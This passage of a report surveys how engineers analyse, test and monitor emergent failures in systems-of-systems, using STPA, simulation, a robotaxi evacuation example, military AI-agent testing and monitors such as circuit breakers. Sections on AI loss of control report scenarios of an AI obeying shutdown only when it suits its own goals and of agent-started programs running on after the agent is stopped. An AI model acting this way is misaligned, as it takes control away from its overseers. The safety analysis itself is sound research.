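People often cite the law in a stronger form, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn explain that this is false in general because it leaves out *K*. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment. Chin and colleagues also stretch the law by applying it to a controller's strength, speed and reach. These matter for control, but the theorem is only about the number of possibilities.

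It also does not determine which outcomes are harmful. A supervisor who would accept any of the 16 combinations has all the control she needs. To show that a person cannot control a particular system-of-systems, one would have to count its disturbances, find out which need different responses, and decide which outcomes are unacceptable.

### The "merely unexpected" objection

The computer scientist John Rushby writes in *On Emergent Misbehavior* that these failures are probably just unexpected, not emergent. He traces them all to engineers' incomplete knowledge of what the components can do, how they interact, or what requirements the whole should meet.

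For example, engineers might verify that a car's brakes and radar together keep a safe distance, and that the brakes and a stability system together prevent skids. Even if both pairs pass their tests, the stability system could still fail in a way that disturbs the brakes and the radar. The work of checking every combination grows quickly, since twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. According to Rushby, such interactions are why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

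A missing requirement is harder to notice, because a system can pass every test of the requirements that were written down. Rushby cites work by Black and Koopman on the requirement that a self-driving car should avoid collisions. "Collision" has no meaning for a brake or a steering motor alone, so a team that works only from the components' specifications might never write that requirement down.

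This gives the word "emergent" a practical use, even if Rushby is right about ignorance. Analysts can use it as a prompt to look for hazards that they can describe only at the level of the whole, such as jams, collisions and blackouts. But a company can misuse the word to suggest that nobody could have foreseen a failure. Calling the race between AWS's Enactors emergent, for example, would not make it less preventable.

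Rushby and Bedau disagree about whether better theories could remove the ignorance. Rushby thinks that weak emergence reflects the weakness of current theories, and notes that traffic models can now predict jams that once seemed mysterious. Bedau holds that even a being with unlimited knowledge would have to simulate the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* describes a similar argument among philosophers, in which Wilson objected that Bedau's concept describes only what people know, although Bedau meant it to describe the systems themselves.

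Rushby has the better case for individual systems, because a shortcut may exist that nobody has found yet. Bedau does not prove that none exists, even for the R pentomino. But the theorem about computers does rule out a single method that works for every pattern. For a designer, the more useful question is whether a particular failure could have been found beforehand with reasonable effort.

### Are emergent failures nearly inevitable?

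Despite his scepticism about the word, Rushby concludes that widespread emergent misbehaviour "seems inevitable" because engineers build systems from components they do not fully understand. Narkevicius and Harris are more definite, writing in *Assuring Human Control Authority over Autonomous Systems* that emergent failures are "unpredictable and nearly inevitable in complex systems", including systems-of-systems.

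Narkevicius and Harris attribute this to an analysis, but their slides give no failure rates or derivation. One of their examples, a fire that halted flights in Chicago, looks more like a common-cause failure than an emergent one.

The claim also needs a time limit. If a system has a constant 1% chance of a serious failure each year, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a century and approaches 100% over longer periods. This is true of any system with a constant risk, however simple. But if its owners learn from experience and the risk halves every ten years, the chance that it ever fails is only about 14%. Whether failure is inevitable therefore depends on whether the risk keeps falling.

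Learning may be slower in a system-of-systems, because every owner's upgrade can introduce new interactions and make old experience less relevant. This is a plausible argument for the pessimists, but neither Rushby nor Narkevicius and Harris measure how fast the risk falls.

Narkevicius and Harris see detecting, diagnosing and correcting emergent failures as a human strength, and they want designers to give people that job. People may be better than machines at recognising something new, but the Patriot crews lacked the information to use that strength, and Waymo's remote agents lacked the time.

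### Theorems, evidence and untested claims

The theorems do not prove that people must lose control of a system-of-systems. One concerns the number of outcomes, not whether they are good or bad. The other rules out a universal method of prediction, but controlling a particular system does not require one. The evidence for the stronger claims about accidents varies widely in quality.

| Claim | Status | Main limitation |
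|---|---|---|
| A controller with few responses leaves many possible outcomes | Theorem | *K* may be large, and the outcomes may be harmless |
| No procedure can tell whether every Game of Life pattern settles down | Theorem | Requires an unlimited grid |
| Accidents can happen when every part meets its specification | Empirical, well established | Individual cases do not show how often |
| Complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents | Empirical, poorly tested | The classification may be circular |
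| Good organisation can make tightly coupled systems safe | Empirical, weak evidence | The organisations studied were loosely coupled |
| Emergent failures are nearly inevitable in systems-of-systems | Untested | No failure rate or time limit |
| Designers can keep a system-of-systems safe when nobody has authority over all of it | Untested | The main examples have a central designer or regulator |

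Perrow suggested testing his theory by defining its concepts more rigorously and applying them to systems he had not used to develop it. Researchers would have to rate each system's complexity and coupling from its design before looking at its accident record, then compare accidents per hour of operation among systems with similar hazards. Robotaxi fleets would suit such a study because several companies do much the same job with different designs, but they keep much of the necessary information confidential, including how often their cars need help.

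## Finding dangerous interactions before deployment

Engineers can look for specific dangers in a system-of-systems before it goes into service, though they cannot foresee every failure. They can draw a diagram of who controls what and work out how the controllers could interfere with each other. They can also let the parts interact, in a simulation or an exercise with real people, and see what happens. Reasoning from a diagram can uncover a conflict that random tests would almost never trigger, while a simulation can show how serious a known conflict would become. Both methods can miss an influence that nobody thought to include.

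### How STPA works

Older methods of hazard analysis usually divide a machine into components, identify how each could fail, and combine the results. This works for a corroding tank but is little help when a problem arises without any component failing. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing and nobody could drive them off. The device and the ferries had all worked as designed, but the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

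STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for unsafe interactions of this kind as well as broken components. It has four steps.

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "Aircraft fly too close together" is a hazard. "The brakes fail" is not, because it names one component and narrows the search too early. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, for example that aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart.
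2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Each controller, whether a person or a program, has rules for making decisions and a picture of the situation, which may be wrong. An arrow on the diagram means that someone can send an order, not that anyone will obey it.
3. They examine every order for unsafe control actions, which come in four types. A controller may fail to give a necessary order, give an order that is dangerous in the circumstances, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
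4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and how a correct order could fail to have its effect. These explanations, called loss scenarios, lead to more detailed constraints, which the designers have to meet.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. This means that every unsafe action belongs to one of the four types, but an analyst can still miss some of those actions.

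STPA doesn't use probabilities. Analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard would normally prevent harm, because the safeguard may fail or may not suit the situation. This stops a team from dismissing a combination of events because it seems unlikely. The drawback is a long list of dangers, which the team can rank by the losses they lead to but not by how often they will happen.

### A fleet in a closed district

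Suppose a company has 60 driverless taxis in a district where a large fire breaks out. The police close the district and tell the taxis to leave. The only way out is Mill Street, which fire engines also need. The junction at the end of Mill Street lets ten cars a minute through, and a queue of more than 15 cars would block the fire station.

The losses to prevent are deaths and injuries. One hazard is that the company's vehicles block a route that emergency vehicles need, so the constraint is that the company's vehicles must leave such routes passable. The control structure has four kinds of controller.

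| Controller | Orders or suggestions | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Close a district or reserve a street | What officers see, and calls from the dispatcher |
| Company dispatcher | Tell taxis to leave an area or stay where they are | A map of all the taxis, and police closures |
| Remote agents | Suggest a route to one taxi | That taxi's cameras and its request for help |
| Each taxi's software | Steer, brake or stop | The taxi's sensors, and messages from the dispatcher and agents |

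The dispatcher's order to leave the district could be unsafe in all four ways.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The police close the district, but the dispatcher leaves the taxis inside |
| Given when dangerous | The dispatcher sends all 60 taxis out at once while fire engines are using Mill Street |
| Given at the wrong time | The dispatcher sends taxis out before the police have cleared Mill Street for them |
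| Wrong duration | The dispatcher cancels the order while some taxis are still inside |

If the dispatcher sends out all 60 taxis at once and they reach Mill Street within three minutes, 30 get through the junction and 30 queue. That is twice as many as the street can hold without blocking the fire station. The dispatcher might give this order because the company's procedure is to clear a closed area as fast as possible, or because the map shows taxis but not fire engines. The company could tell the dispatcher to release only ten taxis a minute.

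The analysts then ask how this better order could still go wrong. Taxis waiting for their turn may ask a remote agent for help. An agent who sees a taxi standing in a closed district would reasonably suggest a route out, and every route out leads to Mill Street. If the agents send out five taxis a minute, 15 cars arrive there every minute and ten leave. The queue reaches 15 cars after three minutes, with 15 more taxis to come.

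The resulting new constraint is that, while fire engines need Mill Street, the dispatcher and the remote agents together must not send taxis into it faster than the junction can clear them.

Checking each taxi alone would not reveal the need for this constraint. A single taxi drives to Mill Street, stops at a safe distance behind the car in front, and leaves when the junction is clear. Separate tests of the dispatcher and the agents would also find nothing wrong, because ten taxis a minute and five taxis a minute are both acceptable. The company could meet the constraint, for example, by making every departure go through one shared counter or by stopping agents from suggesting routes out of a closed district.

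The analysts found the conflict because their diagram included an arrow for the agents' power to suggest routes. Without it, the dispatcher's slower release would have looked sufficient. The diagram does not show the queue, and Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical relationships such as how close components are. Analysts therefore have to identify hidden physical channels themselves, such as the rising temperature that linked a load balancer and a thermal manager in a data centre.

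### Controllers that share authority

The Mill Street conflict came from two actions that were each acceptable alone. Analysts can find such combinations with STPA, but it gives them little systematic help. Andrew Kopeikin developed an extension, STPA-Teaming, to provide that help. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) explains how to list the combinations.

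If two controllers can each take or not take one action, there are four combinations.

| Dispatcher releases taxis | Agents send taxis out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The taxis stay in the closed district |
| Yes | No | The taxis leave in ten-a-minute groups |
| No | Yes | The taxis leave slowly |
| Yes | Yes | The queue blocks the fire station |

Two controllers with two possible actions each have four actions between them, and each action is either taken or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analysts also consider eight orderings, in which one controller starts or stops an action before the other starts or stops a different one. They ask when each combination or ordering would be dangerous. Such a list for Überlingen would have included the air traffic controller telling one aircraft to descend while the collision-avoidance system told the other to descend.

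The lists soon become unmanageable. Five controllers with four actions each have 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Kopeikin's method includes an algorithm that groups combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the work.

The analysts then look for causes in how the team works together. Kopeikin and colleagues define nine features of teamwork to examine, including shared authority, transfers of authority, members who join or leave, and differences in how members understand the situation. In one of their examples, an automated fleet controller revises its plan so often that by the time the human operator approves a version, it no longer suits the mission.

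They also classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found that proposed systems had more of these features than systems already in service. They note that the sample was not representative, but it suggests that designers are planning more complicated teams than the ones they have experience with.

### Evidence that STPA works

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas state that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods had found, along with many more, and took less time and money. In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause. This is a strong test because it compares the analysis with a real event. However, the handbook gives no figures and refers readers to workshop presentations, and Leveson is one of the method's creators.

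The evidence for the extension is weaker. Kopeikin's doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, applied it to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. A second analysis of any system may find something new, so this does not show how much the method contributed. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* applied it to aircraft that must keep laser beams pointed at each other to communicate. The analysis produced recommendations on coordination as well as on individual components, but the system was still an early concept, so there was no operating record to check them against.

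Two groups have recently applied STPA to the loss of control over AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled prompts to help analysts think of causes specific to AI. They went through each part of a simple loop in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system: the human controller, the process, the sensors and the means of intervention. In one scenario, the AI's goals differ from those its operators assume, and it obeys a shutdown command only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals.

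Barrett and colleagues demonstrated the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. They did not compare the prompts with other methods or claim the list is complete. More importantly for a system-of-systems, they left out interactions among several AI agents and between separate systems. Their prompts could help find dangers in the link between one remote agent and one taxi, but not in the queue on Mill Street.

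*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) analyses a hypothetical AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. It reconstructs the company's safeguards from public documents. The paper's control structure has three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent, which can change the company's code.

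The researchers used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios. The scenarios were too specific to be useful, so the researchers had a separate instance of the model group them into broader types, then reviewed the results themselves. They report about 30 types, although their table lists 35. In one, the safety team recognises that it should stop the agent, but approval takes so long that the harm is already done. In another, the team stops the agent, but programs the agent started keep running. A company could test for this by stopping an agent and checking what is still active.

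Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. One compares a safety policy with the controls it would need. In the companies' published policies, they found no named person or team responsible for several important actions, including pausing a model, though the companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally. The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. For example, the same pressure to work faster may lead staff to gradually grant more exceptions, raise alarm thresholds and spend less time on each review. Several safeguards that looked independent would then weaken together, without any of them failing.

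Neither AI study confirmed that its scenarios occur in practice. Carlucci and colleagues say they would need a company's operating data to do so, and they did not rank their scenarios for the same reason. They expect other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Analysts must judge which losses matter, where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which scenarios belong together. A language model can speed up the drafting, but 250 scenarios from one model may all miss the same hazard, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that using one can skew which dangers people consider.

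### Simulation

In an agent-based model, each vehicle, person or program follows its own rules and reacts to the others. A model of Mill Street would give every taxi a starting place and rules for choosing a route and requesting help. A traffic jam might form when the taxis interacted, even though nobody had programmed one. Such models are especially useful for weakly emergent behaviour, which people can derive only through simulation.

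A simulation can also quantify a constraint that came from STPA. Limiting arrivals on Mill Street to ten a minute, the rate at which cars can leave, does not allow for random variation. Suppose cars arrive at random at an average of nine a minute, and the junction clears an average of ten, also at random. In the standard queueing model, more than 15 cars are waiting or passing through the junction about 19% of the time in the long run. At eight arrivals a minute, the figure falls to about 3%. The risk during a single seven-minute evacuation would be lower because the street starts empty, and a simulation could estimate it, but the dispatcher would still need to set the limit below ten a minute.

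Model checking is more thorough, because a program examines every state that a model can reach. The program either proves that no state breaks a given rule or shows a sequence of steps leading to one that does. This works well when there are few states, as in checking for deadlock between two booking programs, but a large system-of-systems may have far too many to examine.

Statistical model checking avoids this difficulty by running random simulations and counting how often they break a precisely stated rule, such as "the queue never exceeds 15 cars". To estimate this probability to within *ε*, with a chance of at most *δ* of being further off, it is enough to run

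*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

independent simulations. For an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, *n* is about 18,400. Remarkably, this number is the same for two taxis and for two thousand, although each run takes longer with more taxis. But an estimate within one percentage point is of little use if the failure happens once in a million runs.

### How much testing can cover

Suppose a system-of-systems has 20 members, and each can be in one of five modes, such as driving, waiting, parking, charging or stopped. Together they have

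5²⁰ = 95,367,431,640,625

possible joint states, or about 95 trillion. Checking a million per second would take three years. Adding one more member would make it 15 years. Even this would cover only the combinations of modes, not the order and timing of changes. The AWS outage, for instance, depended on one program being delayed while another ran a clean-up.

Testers can check many more interactions by concentrating on small combinations of members. Each of the 190 pairs of members has 25 combinations of modes, or 4,750 in total. A single test of the whole system exercises 190 of these at once, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. This is a good way to find a failure that needs only two members in particular modes, but it may miss one that needs three.

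Random testing has a different limit. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure is below about 3/*n*. If each trial simulates one day in a city, then after 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as one day in 1,000. At that rate, a company operating in 100 similar cities would have a failure every ten days on average. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million trials without a failure. These would take about five weeks on one computer at one second per simulation, but more than 8,000 years as real exercises at one a day.

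The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a company runs 3,000 simulations in 30 batches, and all the simulations in a batch use the same traffic and weather. If those conditions determine whether the system fails, the company has effectively run 30 trials, and the failure rate could be almost 10%. The calculation also covers only the conditions that the company samples. A million simulated days without a power cut would provide no evidence about how the system behaves during one.

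### Channels missing from the model

The bound of 3/*n* applies to the simulated system, which may differ from the real one. Suppose each taxi that asks for help sends video to a remote agent at 5 megabits per second, and all the taxis in the district share a mobile-phone mast that can carry 200, enough for 40 taxis. When more than 40 need help, the video arrives late, the agents take longer to answer, and more taxis are waiting and sending video at once.

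If the simulation gives every taxi its own connection, this causal loop cannot occur in it. The company could simulate a million evacuations without seeing the problem and conclude that the simulated fleet's failure rate is below about three in a million, while the real fleet's rate could be far higher. More runs would not help, because every run would repeat the model's mistake.

Modellers can reduce this risk by comparing the simulation with records of real incidents. If real agents slow down when many taxis are waiting and simulated ones do not, the simulation is missing something. Modellers can also list everything the systems share, such as electricity, communications, road space and staff, and test what happens when each runs short. This would probably reveal the overloaded mast, but only if someone notices that the taxis share it.

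Modellers may also have to guess how other companies' systems behave. A robotaxi company can simulate a range of plausible ways a competitor's cars might respond to the same closed street, but the actual response may not be among them.

### Exercises with real operators

An exercise with real equipment includes physical channels even if nobody has thought of them. If 60 taxis request help in the same district, they will overload the mast. An exercise also replaces simulated human behaviour, the most doubtful part of many models, with real people. A real dispatcher might miss a message, telephone a colleague or find an unplanned shortcut, whereas a simulated one might take exactly 30 seconds over every decision.

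Exercises are most useful when they target a particular danger. The company, police and fire service could use the Mill Street scenario as a script and see whether anyone tells the dispatcher where the fire engines are going. This problem might not appear in random exercises for years.

There are usually too few exercises to show that a failure is rare. Participants may also be more alert than usual if they know something will go wrong. Some may know the system unusually well, as the commander in the DARPA swarm exercise did.

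A small exercise also may not overload the remote agents as the San Francisco blackout did. To test for this without stopping hundreds of cars, a company could send its real agents simulated requests from 800 cars and measure how long they take to answer. This test would not show how stopped cars affect traffic or the mobile network.

Police and fire services also have to give up staff time for a joint exercise, and competing companies may have to reveal how their systems behave. Where no central authority can require this, one organisation's refusal can leave a large gap in the test.

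### Testing AI agents for military command

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether existing methods could rigorously test such systems. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO organisations, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that these practices rely on eight assumptions, and that AI agents weaken all eight.

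| Assumption behind the tests | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide its behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two similar-looking actions may have very different consequences |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections are known and fixed | It may gain new tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent and the process is stable | Small early differences can change everything that follows |
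| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory can change its behaviour without a new software version |
| Its objective stays the same | It may reinterpret the commander's intentions |
| Tests of each part are a guide to the whole | It acts on whatever other agents write |
| A person can supervise it | It may act too fast or be too hard to understand |

The 3/*n* calculation is valid only if every trial tests the same system. An agent that remembers earlier trials will be a slightly different system by the thousandth trial. Testers could reset its memory before each trial, but the results would then not describe the deployed agent, which keeps its memory.

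Richard and colleagues illustrate the problem of testing by class with an imaginary system that reassigns military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and another removes the unit protecting the main force, an hour before the attack begins. Both are reassignments, so a tester who samples one action of each kind might test only the harmless one and approve both.

In another example, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. The defect appears only when another agent combines the plans, so testing each planner alone would not find it. Testing the whole group could, but Richard and colleagues cite research showing that the number of tests required grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also cite a review of ten recent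 designs for coordinating agents. In seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a few runs could easily give a misleading result.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably. If the methods mature, they can support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a defined role, or that software blocks certain actions unless they satisfy a written rule. Richard and colleagues also want test results to expire under conditions agreed in advance, and a named owner to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

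Human supervision gets less attention. Richard and colleagues identify it as a problem but do not assess methods for testing it. They note that a high approval rate may mean either that the system is reliable or that operators have stopped checking, and they recommend recording how often and why operators reject the system's advice. Testers could go further by planting a few bad recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the operators catch.

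The report is better evidence of gaps in published methods than of failures in the field. Its sources exclude classified work, which may already address some of the gaps. Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own and mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents work.

### The state of the research

Two reviews from before the spread of language-model agents found that researchers had proposed many methods but done little to evaluate them. In *A systematic map on verification and validation of emergent behavior*, Daun, Keller and colleagues (2020) examined 7,211 papers and found 168 relevant ones, a low proportion that may mostly reflect a broad search. More importantly, they found that few researchers had evaluated or validated the methods they proposed, which included simulation, model checking and monitoring during operation. They concluded that the field was still immature.

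A year earlier, Inocêncio, Gonzales and colleagues analysed 37 studies of systems-of-systems in *Emergent Behavior in System-of-Systems*. The studies mentioned emergent behaviour but did not investigate it deeply.

The reviews are too old to show how well current methods work, and the recent studies of AI don't show it either. Researchers could test the methods by giving several teams the design of a real system as it stood before an accident, without telling them what happened. For the AWS outage, the researchers could count how many teams foresaw that a delayed Enactor might overwrite a newer plan. They should also count false alarms, because a team that lists a thousand dangers may include the right one without helping anyone decide what to fix.

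## Detecting emergent behaviour during operation

A monitor is a separate component that tracks the state of the whole system while it runs. It may detect problems that no earlier test revealed, because influences missing from the model still act on the real system. Richard and colleagues likewise expect part of the evidence about military AI agents to come from monitoring them in service. It is difficult to detect problems early without raising so many alarms that people stop responding.

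### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs state variables to measure. For the taxis leaving the closed district by Mill Street, these might be the length of the queue and the number of cars that clear the junction each minute. It also needs a model of normal behaviour, since 12 waiting cars may be ordinary at rush hour but alarming at 4 a.m. Someone or something, such as a dispatcher who can hold taxis back, must also be able to act on an alarm.

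A monitor can also miss behaviour that starts and ends between readings. If it counts the queue every five minutes, it can miss a queue that blocks the fire station for three minutes.

Readings from different systems need timestamps from synchronised clocks, or causes and effects may appear in the wrong order. Suppose one trading program cancels its orders and another reacts 3 milliseconds later. If the second program's clock is 10 milliseconds behind the first's, the reaction seems to come 7 milliseconds before its cause. Clocks can correct each other by exchanging times, but a faulty clock may send different times to different clocks. In the standard theory, a group needs at least 3*k* + 1 clocks to tolerate *k* faulty ones, so it needs four to tolerate one faulty clock.

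Monitoring can overload people and networks. One serious fault in an industrial plant may push hundreds of variables past their limits, and alarm software then has to identify and hide the alarms that are only consequences of others. On a network that resends unacknowledged messages, the flood of alarms can also start a retry storm and delay the most important alarm.

### Could a monitor have stopped the Flash Crash?

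One proposal for safety-critical systems-of-systems is an independent monitor that compares the actual state of the whole system with its intended state, without examining the processes that produced the actual state. On a road, it would count stationary cars without modelling how any driver or program decides to brake. Such a monitor is much simpler than the systems it watches, is less likely to share their software errors, and needs no access to private programs. The proposal depends on emergent behaviour developing slowly enough for the monitor to detect a deviation early and bring the system to a safe state.

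Proponents of this kind of monitor argue that it could have prevented the Flash Crash of 2010 by stopping trade within a millisecond. The futures exchange already had a similar safeguard, which paused E-mini trading for five seconds using only prices and orders, without any information about the traders' programs.

Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, describes what happened just before the pause. Several traders' sales took the E-mini from just under 1,070 points to 1,062. An automatic order to sell 150 contracts then pushed it to 1,060.25, which triggered more automatic orders and took it to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056, where more automatic orders were waiting. The safeguard then paused trading and interrupted this chain. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

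This is good evidence that a monitor can interrupt a cascade without any model of the programs involved, but weaker evidence that the pause ended the crash. The price of a fund that tracks the same share index began to rise at about the same moment, although its market had no such safeguard. That may have been a reaction to the pause, or buyers may already have been returning. Duffy was also the executive chairman of the company that owns the exchange, and had an interest in defending its safeguards. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original seller's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., so the pause did not work by stopping that program.

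The pause came too late to prevent the crash, as the E-mini had already fallen about 7.5% since 2 p.m. A separate market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell just under 10%, and the threshold at that time of day was 20%. Lower thresholds might have stopped the fall sooner, but they would also have halted trading on calmer days.

The pause did not protect shares on other exchanges either. Procter & Gamble reached its low almost two minutes after the pause began, and Accenture traded at one cent 39 seconds later. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in both shares, but Duffy believes orders then went to exchanges without an equivalent rule.

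A single monitor could not have covered both markets within a millisecond, because light takes almost 4 milliseconds to travel between New York and Chicago, where the futures exchange is based. That delay would hardly have mattered, since the fall lasted thirteen minutes. Setting the threshold and making every exchange obey the same alarm were harder problems.

### Measures of interaction and order

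A price is an obvious thing to watch in a market, but a fleet or a swarm may have no single number that reveals trouble. Some methods therefore look for unusual order among the parts. Entropy measures how evenly the parts are spread over their possible states. If a share *p*ᵢ of them is in state *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

If equal numbers of taxis head north, south, east and west, the entropy *H* of their directions is 2 bits. If 90% head north and the rest split evenly, *H* falls to about 0.63 bits. The drop could come from an error that is sending the fleet down one road or from a concert that has just ended in the north of the city, and entropy alone cannot distinguish the two.

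Mutual information measures how much the state of one part reveals about the state of another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*).

If two taxis each stand still half the time, the mutual information between their states is 0 if they stop independently and 1 bit if they always stop and start together. It would also be 1 bit if both were obeying the same traffic light, so a high value may come from a common cause instead of an interaction.

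Chance coincidences can look like interaction in a small sample. Two unrelated machines with five modes each will show about 0.1 bits of mutual information, on average, in 100 observations. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) deals with a similar problem in measuring order in the movements of a group, such as a flock of birds. It compares the measurements with the range that random noise would produce, which also indicates how many observations are needed.

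Recent measures of causal emergence compare how well the whole and its separate parts predict the future of the whole. One of them is

Ψ = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σⱼ *I*(*X*ⱼ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁),

where *V* is some property of the whole and *X*ⱼ is the state of part *j*. A positive value indicates emergence. Suppose two generators each seem to switch on and off at random, but are in the same state one minute and in opposite states the next. If *V* records whether they match, it predicts its own next value perfectly, which is worth 1 bit. Either generator alone reveals nothing about the next value, so Ψ = 1.

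The same formula can miss far more obvious behaviour. If 100 devices all switch on and off together every minute, the current value of *V* (on or off) again predicts its next value perfectly, but so does the current state of each device. Ψ is then 1 − 100 = −99, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when Ψ is positive does not detect the complete synchronisation.

Szabo (2019), in *Complex Systems Modeling and Analysis*, reviews entropy measures and several other detection methods. Most analyse recordings after the event, depend on an expert to choose the right variables, and have worked mainly on simple models such as simulated flocks. One method needs no previous example of the behaviour. It lists everything the parts could do separately and looks for behaviour of the whole that is not on the list, but for a large system the list becomes too long to compute.

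### Early warning near a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, beyond which they do not recover at all. For example, a server that can handle 35 requests per time step clears a backlog of 10 in two steps if 30 new requests arrive per step, but needs ten steps if 34 arrive. A monitor that measures recovery time can detect this change while the server is still answering every request.

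The usual mathematical model is a first-order autoregressive process,

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *φx*ₜ + *ε*ₜ.

Here *x* is the deviation from normal, *φ* is the fraction of it that remains after one step, and *ε* is a new random disturbance with variance *σ*². When the process is stable, its variance is the same at every step, so Var(*x*) = *φ*² Var(*x*) + *σ*², which gives

Var(*x*) = *σ*² / (1 − *φ*²).

When *φ*, the correlation between successive readings, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the readings roughly quadruples, from 1.33*σ*² to 5.26*σ*², where *σ* is the standard deviation of the random disturbances. A monitor takes a long series of regular readings and checks whether both the variance and *φ* are rising. It needs both because the variance also quadruples if the random disturbances double in size, even when recovery has not slowed.

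Collecting enough readings to estimate *φ* accurately takes time. With 100 readings, the typical error is about 0.04 when the true value is 0.9, so the monitor can easily tell 0.9 from 0.5, but not reliably from 0.85. At one reading a minute, collecting 100 takes an hour and 40 minutes, and conditions have to stay roughly the same throughout.

Several kinds of sudden failure give no such warning:

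- A large shock can push a healthy system past its tipping point, as a long surge in demand does in a retry storm.
- A deadlock or a race depends on the exact order of a few events, and nothing has to slow down first.
- A shared software defect, such as an inability to handle 29 February, can stop every machine at the same moment.
- Conditions may change so quickly that the system fails before the monitor has enough readings.

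Self-adjusting systems can also hide a gradual approach to a tipping point by compensating for it, as Tyszberowicz and Faitelson warn. It may then help to monitor how much the system is compensating instead of the result. For example, a data centre's temperature can stay constant for weeks while its cooling system uses more and more power to keep it there.

### Detection by the parts themselves

*Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) presents DETect, an algorithm in which each part of a system looks for changes in its relationship with its surroundings. Many other methods assume that one monitor can read the state of every part. DETect relies on the fact that the parts produce emergent behaviour and are in turn affected by it. For example, a car's speed has little to do with its neighbours' speeds on an open road but follows them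 closely in a jam, so the cars can detect the jam from this change.

Chen, Du and Wang (2024), in *A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection*, describe how this works in traffic.

1. Each car records its own speed and direction, its neighbours' average speed and direction, how many neighbours it has, and the distance to the nearest one.
2. It uses linear regression to test how strongly its own movements are related to each of the other quantities, and repeats the test at every time step.
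3. It checks the results for a lasting change with a running total called CUSUM.
4. It combines its own result with a score between 0 and 1, which it repeatedly averages with the score of a randomly chosen neighbour. One mistaken car therefore has little influence.
5. Cars with a high enough score report to a central monitor, which declares that emergent behaviour has begun or ended when the number of reports rises significantly.

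A common form of CUSUM is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

where *x* measures the change and *k* allows for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 1 and *h* = 5, a steady *x* of 2 sets off the alarm at the sixth step. A single reading of 5 raises *S* only to 4, after which it falls back.

DETect is not fully decentralised because its last step uses a central monitor. Neighbours could reach agreement by averaging alone if their communication network stayed connected and unchanged for long enough, but Chen and colleagues note that this rarely happens among moving agents.

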